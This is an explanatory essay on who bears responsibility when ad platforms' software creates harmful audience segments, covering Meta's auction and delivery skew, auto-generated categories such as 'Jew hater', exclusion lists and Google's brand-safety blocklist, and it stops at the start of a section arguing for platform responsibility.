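# Responsibility for harmful audience segments that advertising algorithms create without a human choice

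## How ad platforms decide who sees an ad

Online advertising platforms such as Google and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, sell advertisers access to groups of their users. People choose some of these groups. For example, a shoe company asks for runners aged 20 to 40, and the platform shows them the ad. Software creates other groups that nobody asked for. It may offer advertisers a category that no employee wrote, keep an ad from people nobody meant to exclude, or show a job ad mostly to one sex when the employer wanted to reach everyone. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about who is responsible when creating such a group causes harm, and much of the disagreement depends on how the ad systems work.

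In 2021 the campaign group Global Witness bought Facebook ads for real job openings in the United Kingdom. It targeted UK adults and, as the trade publication HRreview reported, specified no gender. Men made up 96% of the people who saw the ad for mechanics and 75% of those who saw the ad for pilots. Women made up 95% of the audience for the nursery nurse ad and 77% for the psychologist ad. All four ads had the same pool of possible viewers, so the gender mix of Facebook's users cannot explain why their audiences differed. A Facebook spokesperson replied that the company's system is meant to "serve people ads they will be most interested in".

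ProPublica's *Facebook Is Letting Job Advertisers Target Only Men* found 15 employers, including Uber, that had advertised jobs on Facebook to one sex only. Someone at each company had selected men or women from a menu. Global Witness made no such selection for its mechanic ad, yet the audience was almost as male as if it had. The group later took similar results from France and the Netherlands to those countries' rights bodies, and both found against Meta in 2025. Dotto (2025) reported the Dutch decision in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, and Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) covered the French one, which Meta disputes.

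### Targeting and delivery

An ad reaches users in two stages, targeting and delivery. During targeting, the advertiser chooses which users may see the ad, and these users are the eligible audience. During delivery, the platform automatically chooses which of them see it. Delivery skew is a difference in demographic make-up between the eligible audience and the users who see the ad.

Meta's 2023 white paper *Toward fairness in personalized ads* describes how the company's system delivers ads. When a user scrolls toward an ad slot, the system gathers the ads whose targeting covers that user, runs an auction among them and displays the winner. It repeats this for each user and each slot, so a campaign's audience is the result of many separate auctions, and no one ever draws up a list of the people in it.

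The advertiser keeps some influence over delivery. Besides writing the ad and setting a budget, it must choose an objective, such as views, clicks or sales, which determines the action the platform's software tries to predict. For the ads in *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023), Global Witness used an objective that favors users likely to click through to a website. But an advertiser can reasonably want clicks without wanting an audience of one sex, and the menu of objectives includes no warning that seeking clicks may produce one.

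Google's system is broadly similar. It ranks competing ads by bid, campaign goals and a quality score, according to Google's *About the Display Network ad auction*. Platforms may differ in how much they influence who sees an ad. For *Automated discrimination*, the European research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch advertised six occupations, from truck driver to nurse, in five countries, targeting the ads only by geographical area, which was mandatory. The group expected each ad to reach roughly the same audience, but reported that Google to some extent, and Facebook especially, "targeted our ads without asking".

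### Where audiences come from

The most familiar way to choose an audience is to select from fixed options. Meta's developer documentation page *Advanced targeting* lists codes for relationship status (single, engaged, married), thirteen levels of education, life events such as "Newlywed (1 year)" and behaviors such as frequent travel. Somebody at Meta wrote these options, and there are few enough for a person to read through.

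Ad platforms also create free-form categories by turning what users enter about their schools, employers, job titles and interests into options that advertisers can search. *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), an experimental study of Facebook's ad system, cites a count of over 1,000 well-defined attributes and hundreds of thousands of free-form ones. No staff could have checked that many by hand. Facebook's software assembled one such free-form category, "Jew hater", from profile text.

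Advertisers can also target specific people by uploading a list of customers, with names, addresses or dates of birth, which the platform matches to user accounts. Meta calls the result a Custom Audience and also lets advertisers build one from website traffic, app use or engagement on Facebook. Advertisers can exclude up to 500 of these audiences from seeing an ad.

A lookalike audience is a group of users the platform selects because they resemble people on a list the advertiser supplied. In the process that Meta's *Lookalike Audiences* describes, the advertiser provides a "seed" of at least 100 people and names a country. Meta ranks the country's users by similarity to the seed and keeps the top 1% for a close match or the top 5% for wider reach, though the advertiser can set any cut-off up to 20%. If the seed consists of people who responded to earlier ads, Meta trains a prediction model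 on up to 180 days of their responses and updates it as new ones come in. TikTok sells a comparable product in three widths, which its *About lookalike audiences* labels narrow, balanced and broad.

To create a lookalike audience, an advertiser provides a seed audience, such as its current customers, and sets a cut-off for how similar new people must be. The platform's model determines how similarity is measured and therefore who is included. A firm whose customers are mostly white may get a mostly white audience even if it never mentioned race. Meta stopped offering lookalikes for housing, employment and credit ads because of concerns about discrimination. For other ads, it warns only that a lookalike may include people who don't share attributes of the seed audience such as gender or geography.

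Finally, the advertiser can leave the audience to the platform. Meta's *Advantage+ audience* describes a setting that widens the pool of users the delivery system may search, while location, minimum age, language and the exclusion of custom audiences stay binding. Mahon (2025), in *Marketing API*, a post on Meta's developer blog, announced that a new ad set (a group of ads with common settings) now gets the wider pool by default if the advertiser accepts the standard options for age, gender and interests. An advertiser who sets narrower limits generally has to switch the setting on or off explicitly. For some sales and app-install campaigns, Meta also accepts age and gender as suggestions rather than limits, and shows the ad to other people when that is likely to improve its performance. Advertisers also have fewer ways to narrow an audience by hand. The trade site PPC Land reported that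 Meta removed exclusions from its detailed targeting on 21 January 2025, citing 22% better performance without them.

These changes matter for responsibility because they move decisions from targeting to delivery. In 2021, an ad aimed at "all adults" looked like a setup for an experiment. As of 2026, Meta's software proposes something close to that by default, a very broad audience in which the platform finds the people likely to respond.

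### The auction

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the rule by which Meta picks the winner for each spot:

total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The platform shows the ad with the highest total value, which combines the advertiser's bid, an estimated action rate and a quality score. The bid is what the advertiser would pay for the action it wants. The estimated action rate is the platform's prediction of how likely the user is to take that action. The quality score reflects factors such as how many people hide the ad and whether its wording is sensational.

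Although the advertiser nominally sets the bid, Imana and colleagues point out that Meta's platform generally uses automatic bidding, in which the advertiser names a budget and Meta bids for each user on its behalf, without reporting the individual bids. Meta's models then control all three quantities. Advertisers can still state preferences about bidding, as Meta's *Bidding* explains, and can cap a single bid. A cap limits how much Meta may spend on a user but leaves Meta to choose which users to spend on.

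Suppose a job ad enters the auction with a bid of 10 and a quality score of 0.02, and Meta's model estimates a click probability of 0.02 for men and 0.01 for women. The only rival ad is worth 0.18 for every viewer.

- When the user is a man, the job ad is worth 10 × 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.22. It beats 0.18, and he sees it.
- When the user is a woman, the job ad is worth 10 × 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.12. It loses, and she sees the rival.

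The model predicted that women would click on the ad half as often as men. If the platform had shown the ad in proportion to those predictions, one viewer in three would have been a woman. But only one ad can win each auction, so the difference in predicted clicks meant that no women saw the ad.

In the same example, the job ad would also reach women if their estimated action rate exceeded 0.016, or if the bid exceeded 16 at their current rate of 0.01. An employer that could afford that bid would therefore reach both sexes with the same ad and targeting. The rival ad's value can also exclude women even when the model predicts the same action rate for both sexes. Suppose the model predicts 0.02 for everyone, so that the job ad is worth 0.22 for both men and women, and the rival is a cosmetics ad worth 0.18 for men and 0.25 for women. The job ad again reaches only men, because another company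 places a higher value on reaching women. *Discrimination through optimization* confirmed through experiments on Facebook that both an ad's content and its budget can skew delivery.

Real auctions are more complicated than this example. Meta's models score individuals, and the scores of men and women overlap. If three quarters of men and one quarter of women reached the threshold of 0.016, and the two groups were equally large, men would make up 75% of the audience, the figure that Global Witness found for its pilot ad. For the audience to be 96% male, men would have to reach the threshold 24 times as often as women. The example also has one rival ad with a constant value, whereas a real auction has many ads whose values vary by user. It keeps the predictions fixed, although platforms track how an ad performs and use the record to steer later deliveries. It also leaves out rules unrelated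 to relevance. Platforms sometimes skip an ad that the same user has just seen, and they spread a budget over the life of the campaign. Meta's *A new system to help ensure ads are delivered fairly* (2023) describes the tool for spreading the budget, a "pacing multiplier" that raises or lowers an ad's total value. Meta now also uses this tool in its Variance Reduction System (VRS), which adjusts bids on US housing, job and credit ads so that the actual audience resembles the eligible one.

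### How sex gets into a formula that does not mention it

The auction rule has no term for sex or race, and the models behind it don't need either as an input. Meta computes the estimated action rate from the ads people have clicked, the pages they have engaged with, and the apps they have installed. Someone who follows pages about car repair will probably get a higher estimate for a mechanic's job ad, and if most people who follow such pages are men, men will get higher estimates on average. Following those pages is then a proxy for sex, meaning a feature that correlates with a protected trait closely enough to stand in for it.

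Proxies for protected traits are hard to remove from ad delivery models. For housing, job and credit ads in the United States and Canada, Meta committed to removing features that draw on protected traits users had reported, features whose names suggest such a trait, and interest segments it had already withdrawn from targeting. A search by name will miss a feature that correlates with sex but whose name doesn't suggest it. Meta had earlier replaced lookalike audiences for these ads with Special Ad Audiences, which ignored age, gender and ZIP code. An outside audit that Imana and colleagues summarize found that demographic bias persisted, and Meta has since discontinued the tool for these ads.

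Some of this skew may reflect accurate predictions that fewer women will click. Meta's white paper gives the example of women who have fewer role models in physics, show less interest in physics careers and so click less often on ads for them. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) concludes from earlier research that where groups respond at different rates, forcing equal delivery would make the system perform worse by its own measure, even if every prediction were perfectly accurate. So a platform can't eliminate delivery skew just by making its models more accurate. Someone has to decide that an even audience is worth some lost clicks, and the formula doesn't provide for that decision.

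### Three kinds of segment that nobody chose

An auto-generated category is a targeting option that software creates from user data without a person writing or approving it. It appears by name in a menu, so an employee could find it before any advertiser does. It has no effect until an advertiser selects it. The platform's review failed to prevent the category "Jew hater" from being offered, but an advertiser would also have had to make a bad choice to aim an ad at it.

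An exclusion list is a set of people, terms or content that an ad must avoid, and software may compile the list or apply it. Gaps in a platform's data can also exclude people, as Corpus and Koenecke found when they worked with a US state agency that advertised help for small businesses on Google. The agency wanted half its audience to be women, but its ads went disproportionately to users whom Google labels male. The agency could have tried to correct this by running separate campaigns for men and women, each with its own budget. But Google labels users "unknown" when it has not inferred their gender, and advertisers cannot target that group directly. Separate campaigns would therefore have excluded every unlabeled user, though neither Google nor the agency set out to do so. These users are more likely to be non-binary, or to be poor, since people with little money tend to leave less data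 online.

Delivery skew can be detected only by counting who saw an ad, because no menu lists it or gives it a name. Advertisers often cannot do this count. In 2019 Facebook gave advertisers a breakdown of their audience by age, gender and location, but not by race, so a landlord whose ad had reached mostly white users could not have learned this from Facebook's reports. *Discrimination through optimization* could measure racial skew only by using audiences built from North Carolina voter records, which list each voter's race.

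The three differ in how easily a person could have noticed them in advance, which affects how much blame a company deserves. A company is easier to fault for a phrase in its own catalog than for a ratio that nobody had computed. But once outsiders have published the ratio, the company can hardly claim ignorance.

### The harms at issue

An automatically generated category can help hate groups reach an audience. An advertiser with a message for antisemites can select them from a list and pay to address them all, instead of having to find them itself.

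Exclusions and delivery skew deprive people of opportunities. Jobs, housing and credit get most of the attention because US law forbids discrimination in advertising them, but the same concern applies to public services. Corpus and Koenecke cite a California campaign for a nutrition benefit that consistently reached too few Spanish speakers. People seldom know about offers they were never shown, so few will complain.

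Grouping people can also expose sensitive traits. A company that aims an ad at people with diabetes learns that those who respond probably have the disease, even if they would not have told the company. Meta has removed targeting options that refer to health, race, religion, political affiliation or sexual orientation. In September 2025 it also began to block custom and lookalike audiences that suggest a medical condition, such as diabetes, or a financial status, such as high income.

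The remaining harm comes from seeing too much of an ad. According to Corpus and Koenecke, audits have found that ads for predatory colleges went more to Black users than to white users, and in such cases the group that sees more of the ads is worse off. In *Beyond Distributive Justice*, Quaresmini, Schiaffonati and colleagues (2026) extend the point to what people believe about themselves. They argue that repeated ads with loose checklists of ADHD symptoms can lead viewers to misclassify themselves, while ads about Alzheimer's disease, which often target older people, may leave younger people with early symptoms unaware of where to get care. Their data come from simulations and from surveys about AIDS advertising in 1986 and 1987, before online platforms existed, so the argument is plausible but untested for online delivery. The finding about predatory colleges is better supported, and it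 means that a disadvantaged group should not always want an equal share of impressions.

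## Offensive categories and exclusion lists produced by software

### The "Jew hater" test

In September 2017, reporters at ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, acted on a tip and found that Facebook's ad-buying site listed "Jew hater" as an audience, with 2,274 members. That audience was too small for Facebook to sell on its own, so the site suggested adding people interested in "Second Amendment", the gun-rights clause of the US Constitution, which would have raised the total to 119,000. ProPublica presumed that the software had found a correlation between gun enthusiasts and antisemites.

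The reporters turned the suggestion down and looked for similar categories. They typed "jew h" and found "How to burn jews", with two members, and "History of 'why jews ruin the world'", with one. Typing "Hitler" brought up "Hitler did nothing wrong", with 15. Facebook described all of these as fields of study. The total was still too small, so they added the SS (3,194 people) and the Nazi Party (2,449), which Facebook described as employers, and finally 194,600 people interested in the far-right National Democratic Party of Germany. Facebook then accepted the order and approved the ad within 15 minutes.

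The reporters spent $30 on three such ads, each promoting an unrelated ProPublica article or post. The ads reached 5,897 people and drew 101 clicks. Most of those people were probably not in the antisemitic categories, because in the order just described the German party accounted for about 96% of the combined audience, assuming the groups did not overlap. The test showed that an advertiser could buy the category and that the order would pass Facebook's checks, but not that anyone had bought it in earnest. A Facebook spokesperson said that the use of such audiences was "not common or widespread".

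About an hour after ProPublica published, the online magazine Slate ran the same test with 18 other categories, which together had fewer than 1,000 members. *Facebook's Offensive Ad Targeting Options Go Far Beyond "Jew Haters"* (2017) lists some of them, including "Kill Muslimic Radicals", "Nazi Elementary School" and, as an employer, "Ku-Klux-Klan", with 123 members. Slate added the same German party to reach 135,000 people, and Facebook approved the ad in one minute. Facebook had set a minimum size for the whole audience but apparently not for each category in it, so an advertiser could include a category with a single member.

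### Who made the category

Both people and software helped make "Jew hater" a targeting option on Facebook. Users typed the phrase, or something like it, into their profiles. Facebook's engineers had made write-in profile fields, such as employer and field of study, available for targeting. Software then turned the entries into categories and offered them to advertisers through autocomplete, without anyone at Facebook reading them first.

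ProPublica wrote that the categories "were created by an algorithm rather than by people", and Slate reported that Facebook had given the same explanation. According to a correction in *Facebook Ads Could Be Programmed to Reach 'Jew Haters' and 'NaziParty' Workers* (Pullen, 2017), Facebook later said that information users entered, not an algorithm, had generated the categories.

Both accounts can be true, because one is about the words and the other is about the targeting option. A person who enters "Jew hater" as a field of study has written something hateful but has not asked Facebook to sell access to everyone who wrote the same. Software created that option, which was possible only because engineers had decided to turn free text from profiles into targeting options without review. That decision is the human choice most directly behind the category, and the people who made it may have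 had no antisemitic phrase in mind.

The explanation that users wrote the terms doesn't account for everything in the episode. No user proposed pairing "Jew hater" with "Second Amendment". When Facebook approved the first ad, its approval screen showed "Jew hater" as "Antysemityzm", the Polish word for antisemitism. The same substitution happened with the other two ads, with a slightly different spelling. Software may have merged entries in more than one language under a single label, in which case some of the 2,274 people never typed "Jew hater".

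Commentators disagreed about how hard the problem was to prevent. In The Atlantic's *Could Facebook Have Caught Its 'Jew Hater' Ad Targeting?* (2017), Susan Benesch, director of the Dangerous Speech Project, said that a person acting in bad faith would have been easier to correct, since "the algorithm doesn't have a bad intention". But Aaron Rieke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology consultancy, said that checking a finite list of categories is a much smaller job than monitoring everything users post. He thought a couple of full-time employees could review tens of thousands of entries fairly quickly.

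### Facebook's response

Facebook's *Updates to Our Ad Targeting* (2017) announced that the company was withdrawing the self-reported fields from targeting because a small percentage of people had entered offensive responses. A week later, Dunn (2017) wrote in *Self-Reported Targeting*, a post on the company's developer blog, that the list contained more than 3 million terms, which was more than Rieke had estimated. The terms came from the fields for school, field of study, employer and job title. After a manual review, Facebook restored about 5,000 of the most commonly used, such as "nurse" and "student".

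That is roughly one term in 600. Facebook could evidently have offered this kind of targeting before September 2017 with a list short enough for people to read. Advertisers who wanted to target a rare job title would have lost out, but the company accepted that loss as soon as keeping the longer list became embarrassing.

Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, published a longer statement, which is reprinted in MarTech's *Facebook will add 'more human review' of ad-targeting options*. Sandberg said that people had written the "deeply offensive terms" into their profiles and that Facebook had missed them because "these terms were used so infrequently" by advertisers and users. Sandberg took responsibility for Facebook's failure to anticipate that anyone would use the feature this way and its failure to find the problem itself, writing "that is on us" about each. Sandberg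 thus admitted an oversight but denied any intent, and philosophers disagree about whether such an oversight is enough for blame.

Dunn also wrote that human reviewers would look at new targeting options before Facebook put them on its menus, and later cases can be judged against the company's promise.

### Interest categories after 2017

Most of the later Facebook cases involved interests, which software assigns to users based on their activity on the site, such as liking pages and clicking ads, so people could be included in these audiences without typing the offending words.

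In 2018 the Danish state broadcaster DR found that "treason" was one of these interests. Experts told DR that intelligence services in authoritarian states could use the tag to identify people they considered subversive, according to South China Morning Post's *Facebook to stop telling advertisers which users are interested in treason*. A Reuters report in The Express Tribune said that about 65,000 users in Russia had the tag. It endangered the people in the category, whereas "Jew hater" threatened people outside it. Facebook's spokesperson said that the company had included "treason" because of "its historical significance" and had now removed it because treason is illegal. The first reason suggests that an employee had considered the term and kept it, but someone may equally have thought of that reason afterwards.

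The division of labor is clearer in a case from later that year. Days after a gunman killed 11 people at a synagogue in Pittsburgh, the news site The Intercept selected the category "white genocide conspiracy theory" from Facebook's menu and promoted two articles to the people in it. Prosecutors thought the gunman might have been motivated by this theory, which holds that outside forces are trying to exterminate white people. Memex's *How Facebook's advertising machine enables 'custom audiences' that include anti-semites* quotes The Intercept's account, which puts the group at 168,000 people. Privacy International's *Facebook allows advertisers to target "white genocide conspiracy theory"* reports that about 157,000 of them were outside the United States, mainly in Africa and Asia.

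BBC News' *Facebook sorry for 'white supremacist ad'* reported that Facebook apologized but stressed that the case differed from ProPublica's because an algorithm, not users, had created the category. Yet The Daily Beast's *Facebook Allowed Advertisers to Target 'White Genocide' Enthusiasts* quoted a spokesperson as saying that newly added interests "are ultimately approved by people". Facebook confirmed to Gizmodo that this category had passed its review in August 2018 and called the approval a mistake. Because software proposed the category and a person approved it, it was not auto-generated in the strict sense. According to The Intercept, a Facebook employee also manually approved the ad campaign, which was named "White Supremacy - Test".

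Being in such a category doesn't show what someone believes, because people who read about a conspiracy theory to debunk it can receive the same label as people who believe it. Facebook told Gizmodo that advertisers had mostly used the category reasonably, for example to promote a university lecture on conspiracy culture.

*Facebook decided which users are interested in Nazis* (Los Angeles Times, 2019) reports that advertisers could target people interested in Heinrich Himmler (nearly 95,000 users) or Josef Mengele (117,150, rising to 127,010 during the reporting). Many of these users may simply have been interested in history, and Facebook said that the few ads bought for these categories linked to historical content. But the newspaper also got approval to target fans of Skrewdriver, a white supremacist punk band. Its 2,120 fans fell short of the minimum audience size, so, as in 2017, the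 software suggested more groups, some of them extremist. It recommended Thor Steinar, a clothing brand associated with neo-Nazism. The newspaper's test ads reached 4,153 people in a day for $25.

Facebook said that software had generated these categories from user activity and that its human moderators should have removed them. It had blocked obvious words, including "Nazi" and "Hitler", but not the names of other prominent Nazis. The newspaper's tip came from a Los Angeles musician who had typed "black metal" to promote a concert and received the suggestion "National Socialist black metal". After reporting the suggestion to Facebook, the musician asked the newspaper, "Why is it my job to police their platform?" Facebook removed the suggestion.

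In April 2020, as false claims about COVID-19 spread, the investigative newsroom The Markup bought an ad aimed at people interested in "pseudoscience", a category with more than 78 million members. The Markup's *Want to Find a Misinformed Public?* (2020) traces the category back to data that ProPublica collected in late 2016. That data also included interests in vaccine controversies and in the "chemtrail" and "New World Order" conspiracy theories. Those three had since disappeared from the menu, so Facebook had apparently removed several conspiracy categories but kept "pseudoscience". It removed that category after The Markup asked about it. The Express Tribune's *Facebook gets rid of 'pseudoscience' ad-targeting category* reports that Reuters then found "conspiracy theory" was also unavailable, and that Facebook said it had paused some other interests while it reviewed its list.

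The Markup's reporter had seen an ad for a hat that supposedly protects the wearer from cellphone radiation. In its explanation of the ad, Facebook said that the maker, Lambs, was trying to reach people interested in pseudoscience. Lambs's chief executive denied having selected the category and said that Facebook had matched the ad to that audience on its own. If the chief executive was right, software both created the category and selected it for this ad. The evidence is one company's word about one ad, but it is consistent with Meta's later shift toward letting its delivery system determine more of the audience.

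### Keywords on Google and Twitter

Advertisers on Facebook mostly pick from a catalog, while those on Google bid on words they expect people to search for, and the possible words are unlimited. BuzzFeed News' *Google Allowed Advertisers To Target People Searching Racist Phrases* acknowledged in September 2017 that this makes Google's system harder to police. But Google also suggests keywords, and when the reporters entered "why do jews ruin everything", its tool returned 77 more, including "jewish parasites". Entering "white people ruin" produced 14, including "black people ruin neighborhoods". The tool drew its suggestions from search trends and from the text of the web page the reporters were advertising.

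Google showed the resulting ads 17 times before it disabled nearly all of the keywords. Google's head of advertising said that the company had failed to catch all of the offensive suggestions and that this was "not good enough". The phrases came from people's searches, and software had selected and recommended them. Google controls which phrases it recommends to advertisers, even though it can't prevent people from searching for a slur.

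The Markup (2020) entered "Black girls" into Google's Keyword Planner, a tool that helps advertisers choose search terms, and received 435 suggestions. Google's filter marked 203 of them as "adult ideas", and many of the remaining 232 would also have led to pornography. "White girls" returned no suggestions. Google said that its filters had not worked as intended, and it appears to have blocked every combination of a race or ethnicity with "boys" or "girls".

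The suggestions did not create an audience, and Google noted that it would not necessarily have approved ads that used them. But they made the tool nearly useless for a company trying to sell ordinary products to young Black people. LaToya Shambo, who runs the marketing firm Black Girl Digital, thought the tool reflected the internet, where pornography companies had published more under these words than anyone else. That explains the software's association but does less to excuse Google, because the scholar Safiya Noble had publicized the same fault in its search engine eight years earlier. Google had corrected the search results but not the advertising tool.

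Twitter let advertisers target people who had posted about or searched for a given word. In January 2020 the BBC bought ads using terms such as "white supremacists" and "anti-gay", and Twitter apologized for failing to exclude them (Tidy, 2020, *Twitter apologises for letting ads target neo-Nazis and bigots*). The Daily Beast's *Twitter Apologizes After Allowing Ads to Target Neo-Nazis, Islamophobes* repeats the BBC's report that Twitter estimated an audience of 67,000 to 81,000 for "neo-Nazi". Ads using terms such as "anorexic" and "bulimia", limited to people aged 13 to 24, could reach up to 20,000.

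On Twitter, advertisers chose the keywords and software found the people to target. Many people who post the word "neo-Nazi" presumably oppose neo-Nazis, so the keyword was a poor way to find extremists. The eating disorder keywords are more troubling, because the young people who search for them probably include some who are ill, and a company selling diet products could have paid to reach them.

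### Excluding people by ethnicity

Software did not create Facebook's most disputed exclusion tool. ProPublica's *Facebook Lets Advertisers Exclude Users by Race*, published in October 2016, describes an ad that reporters placed in Facebook's housing categories, targeting house hunters and excluding anyone with an "affinity" for African Americans, Asian Americans or Hispanic people. Facebook approved the ad, which was not for an actual home, within 15 minutes.

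Facebook said it had introduced these "Ethnic Affinities" within the previous two years as part of a "multicultural advertising" effort, so people at the company had created and named the categories. Because Facebook did not ask its members about race, software assigned users to the categories based on the pages and posts they had liked or engaged with. An advertiser then decided to exclude a group. Facebook defended the option by saying that a company might, for example, exclude the Hispanic group from an English campaign to compare it with a Spanish one.

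A landlord who excludes Facebook's African American affinity group is plainly using the label as a proxy for race, even though the label is inferred and a user could be in the group without being Black. Facebook insisted that affinity was not race, though it had filed the option under "Demographics". Its policies forbade such use, and according to The Markup's *Facebook Got Rid of Racial Ad Categories. Or Did It?* (2021), the company has long argued that complying with civil rights law is the advertiser's job. The New York Times had already taken on part of that job. After someone successfully sued it over housing ads in 1989, it began to review them, and by 2016 its software rejected phrases such as "whites only" and passed coded ones such as "near churches" to an employee.

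*Facebook tweaks race-based ad targeting policy* (2016) reported that in November 2016 Facebook said it would stop advertisers from filtering housing, employment and credit ads by ethnicity. A year later ProPublica again bought discriminatory housing ads, and Facebook approved them despite a review meant to catch such ads. Sandberg then suspended advertisers' ability to exclude ethnic groups from the audience of any ad, according to a Reuters report in Fortune, *Facebook Suspends Ad Targeting That Allows for Discrimination* (2017). Facebook's *Removed Exclusion Targeting of Multicultural Affinity Segments for Ads* (2017) dates the change to 1 December and adds that the company had extended it to other potentially sensitive segments.

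### Brand-safety blocklists

Advertisers also try to keep their ads away from content that might embarrass them, a practice known as brand safety. In 2017, a newspaper found major brands' ads on extremist YouTube videos, and advertisers boycotted the site. Google then introduced new controls, including a blocklist in Google Ads. Advertisers can use Google Ads to search for YouTube videos to advertise on, but searches for blocked terms return no results.

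The Markup's *Google Has a Secret Blocklist that Hides YouTube Hate Videos from Advertisers* (2021) tested 86 terms related to hate in the search that advertisers use to find YouTube videos, and found that Google had blocked less than a third. The Markup identified the blocked terms by sending words to the software interface behind the search, which responded differently to a blocked term than to gibberish. A companion article, *Google Blocks Advertisers from Targeting Black Lives Matter YouTube Videos* (2021), reported that advertisers could not search for "Black Lives Matter" or "Black power" but could search for "White lives matter" and "White power".

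The pattern of blocks gives some evidence of who made the list. According to The Markup's *How We Discovered Google's Social Justice Blocklist for YouTube Ad Placements* (2021), some blocks covered only an exact phrase, so Google blocked "Black power" but allowed "blackpower". Others covered any phrase containing a particular word. Google blocked "Muslim fashion" and "Muslim parenting" but allowed "Christian fashion" and "Jewish fashion". A few covered a string of letters anywhere in a search, so Google blocked every search containing "sex". The Markup took the varying strictness as a sign of deliberate discretion and suggested that Google was using pattern-matching rules.

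If so, people wrote the rules and software applied them to phrases that nobody had considered. Someone probably did choose to block "Black power", since the rule fits that phrase and little else. But a rule about the word "Muslim" would have blocked "Muslim fashion" even if nobody had thought of that phrase. The people who wrote such a rule could have discovered its effect by testing a few ordinary phrases. Google confirmed that it blocks terms but would not explain how it chose them, so this explanation remains an inference.

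Such a list mainly hurts the people who make the videos, because YouTube shares advertising revenue with them. The Markup's examples of hidden videos include a song, news reports and a home fitness instructor's fundraiser. The block also hid some videos critical of Black Lives Matter.

Google responded by blocking 44 more of the hate terms and said that the tool "did not work as intended". It had already fully or partly blocked 20 of the 62 social and racial justice terms that The Markup had compiled with advocacy groups. It now blocked 52, including "Black excellence" and "civil rights". Google also made the tool respond to newly blocked terms as it does to gibberish, so nobody can repeat the test.

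### What the platforms could have foreseen

A company can foresee that hateful categories will appear without foreseeing any particular one. Before September 2017, Facebook had some excuse for not foreseeing either, because ProPublica had downloaded more than 29,000 of its categories in 2016 and found nothing antisemitic among them. Still, Facebook knew that its users sometimes wrote hateful things, since it had rules against them, and it knew that profile text became targeting options. Anyone who combined those facts could have predicted that hateful categories would appear, but according to Sandberg nobody did.

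That excuse no longer held after 2017. Facebook had published an explanation of the failure and a remedy, and the later cases were failures of that remedy. Google and Twitter had also been warned. In the same week as ProPublica's report, more than two years before the BBC's test, CBS News noted that The Daily Beast had found a similar problem on Twitter.

The repetition is weaker evidence of negligence than it looks. Journalists search for the worst entries and report those, and nobody outside Facebook knows how many bad terms its reviewers rejected for each one they let through. Facebook told Gizmodo that it had removed 5,000 problematic options in August 2018, so the reviewers were catching some. Any review of a list this long will miss a few, and some terms are ambiguous. For example, Facebook kept "NPD Group", which could mean a German far-right party or an American market research firm,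 after finding that the users it covered were interested in the firm.

But this defense works only for terms that are obscure or hard to interpret. A reviewer who approved "white genocide conspiracy theory" could read the phrase, and Himmler is a well-known name. Reporters found such categories with little more than a search box and $20 or $30, and Facebook could have run the same searches at any time. The repeated cases therefore show that the platforms could foresee this kind of category and had a cheap way to look for it, but not that every miss was careless.

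Sometimes removing a term did not work either. Facebook banned US militia groups in August 2020 and said it had removed "militia" as a targeting term that summer. The following March, a watchdog group showed reporters that Facebook's software had assigned an interest in "militia" to an account the watchdog used for research, according to BuzzFeed News' *Despite Ban, Facebook Continued To Label People As Interested In Militias*. Facebook could not immediately explain why.

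In January 2022, Meta made its broadest attempt at a cleanup by removing the options that referred to health, race and other sensitive topics. Chen (2021), in *Updating Meta's Detailed Targeting options starting January 19, 2022*, explained that these included related causes, organizations and public figures, and gave "Chemotherapy", "Jewish holidays" and "LGBT culture" as examples. Meta's stated reasons included advice from civil rights experts on preventing advertisers from abusing the options. Shortly before the removal, The Markup's Citizen Browser project, which collects Facebook data from paid volunteers, recorded ads for HIV treatment aimed at Germans with interests such as "World AIDS Day". The Markup's *Facebook Says It's Dropped "Sensitive" Ad Targeting Categories* (2022) also reports that a clinical trial company openly assumed that people with an interest in a disease had it.

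The removal left many proxies behind. The Markup's *Facebook Promised to Remove "Sensitive" Ads. Here's What It Left Behind* (2022) compared the old and new menus and used Facebook's audience estimates to measure how much the options overlapped. Meta had removed "BET" (Black Entertainment Television) but kept "BET Hip Hop Awards", whose audience was 99% the same. It had removed "Fox News Channel" but kept "Judge Jeanine Piro", one of the channel's personalities, and 86% of the users with an interest in her had also had the "Fox News Channel" interest. Advertisers were using such options. The genealogy company Ancestry combined "BET Hip Hop Awards" with "telenovela", and Facebook advertised its own groups to people interested in the Black music magazine *Vibe*.

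A reviewer reading names might well consider "BET Hip Hop Awards" harmless, so the failure is less obvious than with "Jew hater". But Facebook's suggestion tool had recommended the awards to advertisers who searched for "BET", so the company's software had already linked the two. Meta could have measured the overlap, as The Markup did. Meta removed several of the proxies after The Markup asked about them.

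Legitimate advertisers had to work around the change too. Daniel Carr, who recruits gay and bisexual men for medical studies, switched from "LGBT culture" to "RuPaul's Drag Race" and found as many participants as before. Carr complained that the removal had "not actually changed anything" except what Facebook could say about itself. The removal also makes responsibility harder to assign, because an advertiser who picks a television show can say it was looking for fans of the show, and the platform can say it sells access only to those fans.

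The problem persisted on X, formerly Twitter, in 2025. The research group AI Forensics examined X's public ad archive, which discloses the keywords that advertisers used. Its report *When Personal Becomes Profitable* (2025) found that major brands had targeted people by political opinion, sexual orientation, religion and health. The oil company TotalEnergies had excluded users interested in Green politicians and environmental activists. The advertiser wrote that exclusion list, and X's software determined which users it covered. CDT's *Joint Statement against X's Sensitive Ads Targeting* (2025) adds that the media company Brussels Signal had targeted users who had engaged with keywords related to far-right parties.

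X's policies already prohibited using keywords to target people by sensitive categories, according to a rule quoted in AI Forensics' full report, *How 𝕏 Lets Brands Target Your Sensitive Data*. The German civil liberties group GFF explained that advertisers could get around the prohibited categories by typing suitable keywords. EDRi's *Civil society files joint DSA complaint against X* (2025) reports that nine organizations complained on 14 July 2025 that X had broken the European Union's Digital Services Act. AI Forensics had found the keywords in X's own archive, covering September 2023 to May 2025, so X could have checked them against its rule.

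## Two opposed answers: the platform, or its users, advertisers and market

People disagree more about who is to blame when a job ad reaches mostly men than when a platform offers advertisers a category such as "Jew hater", which an employee could have read and removed. Auditors, civil rights groups and some regulators blame the platform for the job ad, because its software selected who saw it. Meta replies that the software responds to what users like, what advertisers ask for and what other advertisers will pay.

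### The case for holding the platform responsible

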